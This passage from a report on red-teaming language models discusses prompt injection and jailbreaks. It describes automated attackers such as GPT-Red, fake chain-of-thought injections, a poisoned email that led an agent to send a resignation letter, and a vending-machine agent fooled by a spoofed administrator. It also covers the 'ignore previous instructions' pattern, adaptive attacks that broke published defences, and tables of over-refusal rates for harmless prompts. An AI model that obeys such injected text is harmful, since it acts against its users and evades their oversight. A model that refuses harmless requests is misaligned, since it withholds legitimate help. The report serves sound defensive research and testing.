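| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
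| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. But Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones.

Microsoft's red team tested one of the Phi-3.5 models, released in August 2024, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. After the cycle of attacks and retraining, the model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. A role-play spread over several turns still got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech.

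### Training a model to attack

The cycle can run only as fast as somebody supplies new attacks, so developers have trained models to write them. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that attackers trained this way tend to produce nearly the same successful attack again and again. To get more variety, they gave the attacker many different goals and an extra reward for attacks that differed in style or tactics from its previous attempts.

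By late 2025 OpenAI was using this approach on a finished product, the agent mode of its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker drafted an injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the agent and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the injection, and repeated the process several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expected its own attacker to find weaknesses before they did.

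One attack it found resembles the email assistant example. The attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser's model on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards.

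OpenAI explained the method but published no success rates from before and after this training, so its account doesn't show how well the training worked. It wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the realistic aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. David C had already reached much the same conclusion.

### GPT-Red

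In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger version of the same idea in *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI built the GPT-Red model from GPT-5.5 to attack other models and keeps it separate from its products. The technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that the training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and calls it the largest documented safety training run.

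The attacker and a group of defender models train together, in a method called self-play. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a defender, an ordinary task such as answering a question from a user's email, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. It shows GPT-Red limited information, usually the user's latest message and the one item GPT-Red may alter, such as the body of an email.
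3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the result and revises it.
4. GPT-Red submits its final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real attacker couldn't reach, it earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task.
6. The software scores both models and updates their weights.

GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack reaches its goal. The defender earns a reward when it both resists the attack and completes the user's task. Without the second requirement, the defender could earn rewards by stopping work whenever it opened an email, which would make it useless.

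As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. Early in training it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions, and later it wrote what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks. Many current models write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they act. These attacks imitate that text so that the model treats the attacker's words as its own plan.

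In one example, a user asks for a printable agenda for a children's flag-football camp. The agent searches the web, and one result contains text in the style of a model's reasoning, saying the agenda must tell people to wire all registration fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda, but GPT-5.6 identified the text as a malicious injection and ignored it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They added many defenders with different weaknesses so that no single type of attack would beat them all. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks found on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

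### What the GPT-Red figures measure

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in several versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Less powerful forerunners of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models. The most quoted results come from OpenAI's announcement, and a later figure for indirect injection comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They measure different things:

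| Result | What it measures | Model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 84% against 13% | Share of scenarios in which GPT-Red, and human attackers, succeeded with an indirect injection | GPT-5.1 |
| Over 95%, falling to below 10% | Success rate of fake chain-of-thought attacks used as direct injections | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0.05% | Share of GPT-Red's direct injections that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Sol |
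| 3.77% | Average success rate of indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The 84% measures the attacker's strength. OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 public competition, which differed from those GPT-Red had trained on, and compared GPT-Red's attacks with the ones people had written. The target, GPT-5.1, had never trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from practising on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without practice, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

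The fall from over 95% to below 10% is the clearest evidence that training can fix a specific weakness. The technical paper reports the same change as a rise in resistance, from 5.2% on GPT-5.1 to 95.9% on GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI knew about this technique and trained against it, and the comparison spans several releases, so the improvement can't all be due to GPT-Red's final version.

The most impressive figure, 0.05% or one attack in 2,000, is the least relevant to the email assistant because the email scammer uses indirect injection, for which Sol's failure rate was about 75 times higher. TechRepublic points out that these rates describe attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach. A real attacker can make many attempts, but a real product also has safeguards around the model.

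Comparing the 84% with the 3.77% would exaggerate the improvement, because the first is the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded and the second is the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded.

To test whether the training also worked on attacks that GPT-5.6 had never seen, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training some collections of tasks and everything involving agents that write software. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, although scoring errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures. The model had clearly learned more than a list of wordings, but the strongest unfamiliar attacks still had a fair chance of success, and the researchers call robustness "far from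 solved".

In Gray Swan's test, whose attacks came from public competitions, GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse than the 0.05% suggests.

OpenAI says the extra resistance did not affect the model's normal abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. It says it designed tests for such refusals, but it gives no figures from them. Those figures would have been worth publishing, given the results Li and colleagues got with simpler training methods.

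The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of attack. OpenAI's August system card update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), rates the new versions of Sol and Luna as about as resistant to jailbreaks as their recent predecessors. Less of GPT-Red's training had covered jailbreaks, images and long conversations. A model that has become much better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email may be no better at refusing a dangerous request from its user.

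Training may also be the wrong fix for some of the weaknesses GPT-Red finds. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by adding false details to a message to make it look as if a trusted administrator had sent it. The model could be trained to doubt such messages, but ordinary software can instead check who sent them.

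### More attacks, weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which a red team that found more attacks produced a less safe model, contrary to what GPT-Red's size might suggest.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

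One attack used prewritten text that imitated the markers separating the parts of a chat. The other two rewrote an injection up to about 250 times per task, searching for a weakness. For each copy, the researchers reported the highest hijacking rate among the three attacks. That rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy recorded good behaviour. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. Its last column gives results for a third attack tool, which the researchers built.

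| Hijacked tasks out of 40, worst case | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks, so the main result depends mostly on the third, a gap of eight tasks. This is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but it gives little reason to think that a larger collection usually produces a weaker one.

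#### The same trick in different words

He and colleagues suggest this happened because both tools kept reusing a few techniques. One is to announce that the user's task is finished and then give new instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. Once one of these works, a tool can earn more rewards by applying it to task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool satisfied one of these features by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. As Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a vendor that boasts of testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks may have tested it against a few attacks many times.

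To check this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack, and sorted the descriptions into a dictionary of basic techniques. They then measured how fully the dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept discovering useful techniques, the score should have kept rising as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two measurements.

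Their remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an additional reward for new techniques:

novelty reward = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is how fully the known techniques explain it. A successful rewording of an old trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn only 0.1. A successful attack with a new trick might have an E of 0.1 and earn 0.9. Nonsense earns nothing because it fails. The software rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the tool can't earn the reward again by returning to a technique it has already used. On the unfamiliar attacks, PIPETTE's dictionary reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B.

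#### Keeping the model useful

Ordinary adversarial training also made the models less useful. When nobody was attacking it, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's tasks before training, but only 15% to 16% after supervised training on either tool's attacks. Part of the improvement in its security score came from this loss of ability, because an agent that does less is harder to hijack.

This also complicates the main comparison, because the copy of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks completed 61% of normal tasks, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's completed 55%. Some of the gap in hijacking may therefore reflect how capable each copy remained, and not only the variety of the attacks.

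He et al. attribute part of the lost usefulness to crude scoring. The standard method gives an agent 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker money, although the two mistakes call for different corrections.

PIPETTE adds a score for each token. After the agent has responded, the software works out how probable each token would have been if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection, and how probable if someone had told it to obey:

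token score = log(probability when told to ignore ÷ probability when told to obey)

Tokens that belong to the user's task score above zero, and those that serve the attacker score below zero. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of normal tasks before any of this training and 65% after all of it.

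The method also worked on larger models. The more effective of the two searches hijacked OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks, even though OpenAI had trained that model to give its developer's instructions priority. After PIPETTE's training, the search succeeded on four. The training reduced the number of hijacked tasks for another model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 28 to two, but that model then completed somewhat fewer of its users' tasks while under attack.

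These are small tests. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would be hijacked in normal use. The model that wrote the attacks was small, and a stronger attacker with more attempts might have done better. Nobody has compared the language model's judgements about techniques with those of human experts. The attack collections differed in size and in how the tools gathered them, and the researchers don't claim that a lack of variety was the only cause.

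The experiment doesn't refute OpenAI's results either. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to avoid this kind of repetition, while He and colleagues' tools each attacked a single fixed model. But OpenAI's evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes largely from its researchers' reading of them. Counts of distinct techniques would be more informative than the attack totals that OpenAI and others report.

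### When a team can't train the model

Most companies that build an email assistant use somebody else's model and can't retrain it. They can switch to a different model, change the text around the email, or limit what the model can do if an email misleads it.

Moving to a newer version of a model can greatly improve its resistance to attacks with little effort. A team whose assistant ran on GPT-5.1 would have stopped most fake chain-of-thought attacks by moving to GPT-5.6. The most powerful version isn't necessarily the safest choice, since attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests succeeded slightly less often against the smaller Luna than against Sol.

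However, one model name can refer to more than one release, so a team needs to record exactly which release it tested. From 6 August, ChatGPT used a new release of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding tool Codex stayed on the July release, and OpenAI had to distinguish them by month.

Suppliers' test scores are also a weak basis for choosing a model. On OpenAI's test of known injections through connected apps, the August release of Sol scored a perfect 1.000, but so did the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Since the test doesn't show which model resists injections better, a team learns more by trying the attacks its own red team found on each one.

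Changing the instructions requires fewer resources than retraining the model, but it is less reliable. He and colleagues tested two common methods on Qwen3-4B without retraining. One marks outside text to show that it is data, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. The table compares average results over five kinds of prewritten attack for these two methods, retraining, and CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

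| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% |
| Marking outside text as data | 29% | 43% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17% | 49% |
| CaMeL | 2% | 37% |
| PIPETTE's retraining | 0.5% | 58% |

Marking the text made almost no difference overall, and practically none against attacks that imitated the markers in a chat. Repeating the request halved the attacks' success rate and slightly increased the number of tasks completed, a good result for one extra sentence. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks without any training but made the agent less useful. These figures come from one small model and from attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, so a team shouldn't expect the same percentages in its own product.

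OpenAI advises Atlas users to give the agent specific tasks, because a broad request, such as reviewing all their email and taking whatever action is needed, makes it easier for a hidden instruction to influence the agent. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account.

Teams that run an open-weight model can also retrain it themselves. They then have to check for side effects that a supplier would otherwise test for, such as an assistant that refuses to read the second half of an email.

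## Checking that a fix holds

Suppose the developers of the email assistant have moved to a newer model, and the scammer's link no longer appears in the summary. A retest to find out whether the weakness is gone has five steps:

1. Replay the original attack many times, in the conditions where it first worked. This measures how often the recorded attack still succeeds. It can't show whether the fix covers anything beyond that one email.
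2. Try variants that change the wording, language, hiding place or goal of the instruction. These show whether the fix is broader than the recorded example, but only in the directions the testers thought of.
3. Let an attacker who knows the defence adapt to it, revising each attempt in light of the last. A success proves that the fix is incomplete. A failure shows only that this attacker ran out of time or ideas.
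4. Run ordinary tasks, both with and without an attack. This measures what the fix has cost the user. It is no evidence of security, but without it an assistant that refused to read any email would pass.
5. Repeat the retest after every update to the model or the software around it, because the results describe only the version that the team tested.

### What twenty failures prove

Suppose 8 of 20 attempts succeeded before the fix and none of 20 succeeded after it. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of all eight successes falling in the first 20 of the 40 attempts would be about 1 in 600. The fix almost certainly helped, but the testers don't know how low the success rate is now.

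If the email now works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^20. The usual way to find an upper bound is to ask which value of p would make this result happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If an attack fails 20 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%, because any higher rate would produce 20 straight failures less than 5% of the time. At 14%, a scammer who emailed a thousand users would mislead about 140 of them.

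For larger tests there is a shortcut called the rule of three. With n attempts and no successes, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts with no successes. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

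The bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. If they sent one email 300 times, the bound covers only that email, not reworded versions of it. Drawing 300 different wordings at random from a large collection is better, but it can still miss a wording that works every time, which a scammer who finds it will use in every email. If one wording in 200 is like this, the chance that none of the 300 is such a wording is 0.995^300, or about 22%.

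*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This filter doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which is a better reason to trust it than the 0.02% bound on the attacker's success rate that the rule of three would give. The rule assumes a constant chance of success, and this attacker learned from its failures.

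### Fixed attacks make a defence look stronger

Testing a fix with variants of the original attack is better than only replaying that attack, but a prepared list of variants is still a fixed test. If the variants all reword one trick, as many of the training attacks that He and colleagues examined did, the retest will miss other tricks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests of seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. When the researchers replayed known injections unchanged, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. They then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection each time. These attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five agents.

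The fixed test also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. GPT-5.5 had the best score, at 0.49%, and Sonnet 5 was in the middle at 2.05%, yet Sonnet 5 held up far better than GPT-5.5 against adaptive attacks. Kimi K2 scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on the fixed test but had the worst result on the adaptive one. A team that chose its model by fixed-test scores could easily have picked one that was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

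The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted only to change the model's answer, but on 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted to change something in an application. For the email assistant, putting a false warning in the summary is an attack of the first kind and forwarding the inbox is an attack of the second, so the testers should report results for the two kinds separately.

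Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test of the company's own assistant. An automated attacker repeatedly revises a malicious email, using the assistant's responses to improve it. The attack succeeds if the assistant discloses sensitive information and fails if it simply summarises the email. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can, because weak ones are a poor measure of how susceptible a system is.

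In May 2025, Google DeepMind described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini. Defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks weakened once the attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind credited this testing, among other efforts, with making Gemini 2.5 more secure than any earlier Gemini family. Five months later, another team showed how much room for improvement remained.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

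*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The title refers to the advantage real attackers have because they can study a defence after the defender has committed to it. Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used fixed attacks or automated ones not designed to beat the specific defence.

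The team chose a method of attack to suit each defence. The automated methods all repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising attempts. One method used a language model to rewrite the injections, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did on a much larger scale with GPT-Red.

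The rewriting method was tested against eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table compares the method with a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo. The figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a specially trained model.

| Defence | How it works | Standard injection succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
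| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Separate model flags attacks | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Separate model flags attacks | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate model flags attacks | 15% | 90% | 39% |
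| PIGuard | Separate model flags attacks | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt tuned on known jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, the training method that also taught Llama 3 to refuse harmless second questions. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team got past it every time.

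Keeping the defence's design secret would have stopped only a minority of the attacks. Against MELON running on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the researchers gave it a full description of the defence, and in 76% when they gave it no information.

Some of the attackers had advantages that an email scammer might lack. Against the separate detectors, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. The results also depended on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have overcome these defences too, but they didn't test this.

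They also left out designs such as CaMeL, because most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed against them. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a trained model, a cautious prompt or a detector on the basis of fixed tests, but they don't show how well a restrictive architecture works.

#### What the human attackers added

More than 500 people wrote injections for a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They submitted the injections one at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and beat every challenge.

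The automated search had also attacked 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because many of them attempted each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A large crowd is therefore more thorough than one automated search, but one person may not be.

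Few companies can recruit 500 attackers to retest an email assistant. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, since they are well placed to know its weaknesses. They also recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. People are also useful for checking automated results. One attacking model learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, but this exploited the scoring and was not evidence about the defence.

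### Does the assistant still work?

The last column of the table shows why the retest needs its fourth step. Adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, but Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent security may therefore come from Gemini's reduced ability to complete tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still provide their modest protection if someone tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

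The tasks that testers run under attack are just as important. If a scammer can make the assistant abandon an entire inbox by sending one suspicious message, the fix has replaced a security problem with a way to disable the product.

The ordinary emails in the retest should include some that resemble attacks, such as a bank's real fraud warning or a manager's message that begins with the word "important". By the same arithmetic as in the replay, an assistant that handles 20 of these emails correctly could still mishandle 14% of all such emails.

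### How persistent should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence doesn't provide real security if an attacker can break it within 24 hours using a cluster of rented processors.

Others consider that standard unrealistic. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, point out that companies limit how many requests an account can make, and may warn or suspend people who keep sending attacks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that capping the number of attempts made stronger models considerably safer but did little for weak ones. Ten attempts per request were enough to beat the small model Qwen3-8B every time.

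Making attacks more expensive also helps. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way to train agents to resist injections. After the training, fewer attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded, and the successful ones took an average of 227 queries, up from 109. Their average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost would deter an attacker who had to pay it for every victim and expected to earn $20 from each.

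The email scammer is in a better position. They can open their own account with the same assistant, test injections there until one works, and then send it to strangers. If one injection works on many users, $34.90 spread over 10,000 emails adds about a third of a cent to each. Account limits slow down the testing, but they do little against the scam itself because each victim's account receives only one email. Higher costs protect users best when attackers have to start again for each target, for example because each company has set up its assistant differently.

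*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that people often disagree about whether a defence works because they assume different attackers. The paper assumes an attacker who controls some of the text that an agent reads, knows the defence and can keep revising the attack, but can't alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. A competent email scammer roughly fits this description. A test also has to specify how many revisions the attacker gets.

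#### Results by number of attempts

For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios at Google DeepMind in which an agent reads a prompt injection while carrying out a user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the agent log someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. Each agent had 20 queries, for a total of 320.

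VentureBeat reported figures for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, taken from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) gives results for jailbreaks of Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Target | Attacks that succeeded with fewer attempts | Attacks that succeeded with more attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% within 150 | 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
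| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% within 150 | 90% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without added safeguards | 17.8% at one | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% within 5 | 31% within 40 | *Diagnose Before You Refine* |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Each row shows how much the result depends on when the testers stop. Recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on replayed attacks from Gray Swan's public competition, but Kurakin and colleagues still broke a third of their scenarios against Argon.

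These figures may overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini, and they gave the attacker harmless goals, which a model may be less likely to resist than a request to steal money. They chose harmless goals to measure whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all. An attacker could also build a harmful action out of several steps that each look harmless.

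The Opus figures also show that the formula for repeated attempts can overestimate how often attacks succeed. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time within 20 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt. Testers therefore have to make all 200 attempts, because they can't calculate the result from the single-attempt rate. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero even without those safeguards.

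The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* compared 11 jailbreak methods under equal limits. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to plan its attacks, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 attempts, while trying random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 attempts, random variations were ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. A small number of attempts can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on a search tool, and adversarial training seemed to help much more under a short search for attacks than under a longer one.

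*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives an attack less credit the more attempts it needs. This is convenient for ranking attacks but less useful to a defender, because a low score could mean either that few attacks succeed or that many succeed only after repeated attempts. An email assistant's developers might accept a few persistent failures in the first case, but would have a reason to limit attempts in the second. A curve of success rate against number of attempts distinguishes the two cases.

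#### What a fair test should state

A retest report for the email assistant should give the number of scenarios, the maximum number of attempts in each, and the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and the maximum number of attempts. It should also name the attacking model or describe the human attackers, and state what information they had about the defence, what feedback they received and what the search cost.

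Several hundred attempts per scenario is a reasonable minimum. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the median successful attack took 110 queries, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed more than half of the successes.

The attacker's skill matters as much as its persistence. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon, Flash broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. A tester who applied the rule of three to that result would have put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 3%. Argon broke 13 of the scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself with the same number of queries.

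A search for attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another method of training agents to resist injections, attacked its models with PISmith. Against most of the models and defences, PISmith never had a success to learn from. The paper states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### Testing again after an update

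A new model can do better than an earlier one on some safety tests and worse on others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but that it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of safety in coding and computer use. A company that replaced the stronger of those two with Mythos 5 would have gained protection against prompt injection but lost some protection in coding and computer use.

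A fix also needs rechecking when the software around the model changes. The assistant may gain a new tool, such as one for sending email, or a developer might shorten the standing instructions to save money and delete the sentence that repeated the user's request.

The team can keep the original email, and every variant that worked, as a set of tests that runs automatically before each release. This takes little effort and catches old weaknesses that return. The adaptive search takes more effort, so it makes sense to run it only when the model, tools, permissions or defences change. Google also uses specialist red teams and outside programmes to look for new attacks on its Workspace products, which include Gmail, and adds what they find to its catalogue.

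Retests are necessary even when the product hasn't changed, because attackers get better tools. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, which allowed attackers up to 150 queries, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks from a model of its own generation in 82% of scenarios and those from the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 31%.

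## Detecting attacks: what existing monitoring catches and what it misses

Some attacks will still work after the most careful retest, so the blue team also has to detect them. Google's fourth lesson was that established methods can detect many attacks on AI systems, though prompt attacks may need additional methods. Whether ordinary monitoring is enough depends mostly on the trace an attack leaves. An attacker who steals a password has to log in with it, and security teams have monitored login records for decades. But if the attack is a persuasive sentence hidden in an email, the email may be the only trace.

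### What ordinary logs record

| Attack | Trace in ordinary logs | What the logs can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model file | A login from an unfamiliar place, then a very large transfer | A slow transfer from an account that often moves large files |
| Adding a backdoor to a model | A change to the model file, with the account that made it | Whether an authorised engineer's change was malicious |
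| Poisoning web pages | None, because the change happens on somebody else's website | The whole attack, until the developer inspects the data |
| Copying a model by questioning it | Far more requests than a normal customer makes | Requests spread over many accounts |
| Altering a photograph to fool a model | An ordinary upload | The pattern of noise |
| Hiding an instruction in an email | An ordinary delivery | What the sentence tells the model to do |

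Google's claim holds up well for stolen files and altered models, as long as someone keeps and reads the logs. A conventional control also helps against copying a model through bulk queries. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). The limit slows the copying, and the blue team can investigate any account that keeps reaching it.

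The email is harder to detect because it causes only events that the system is supposed to produce. Mail arrives, an assistant reads it, and a user sees a summary.

### Following an email through the system

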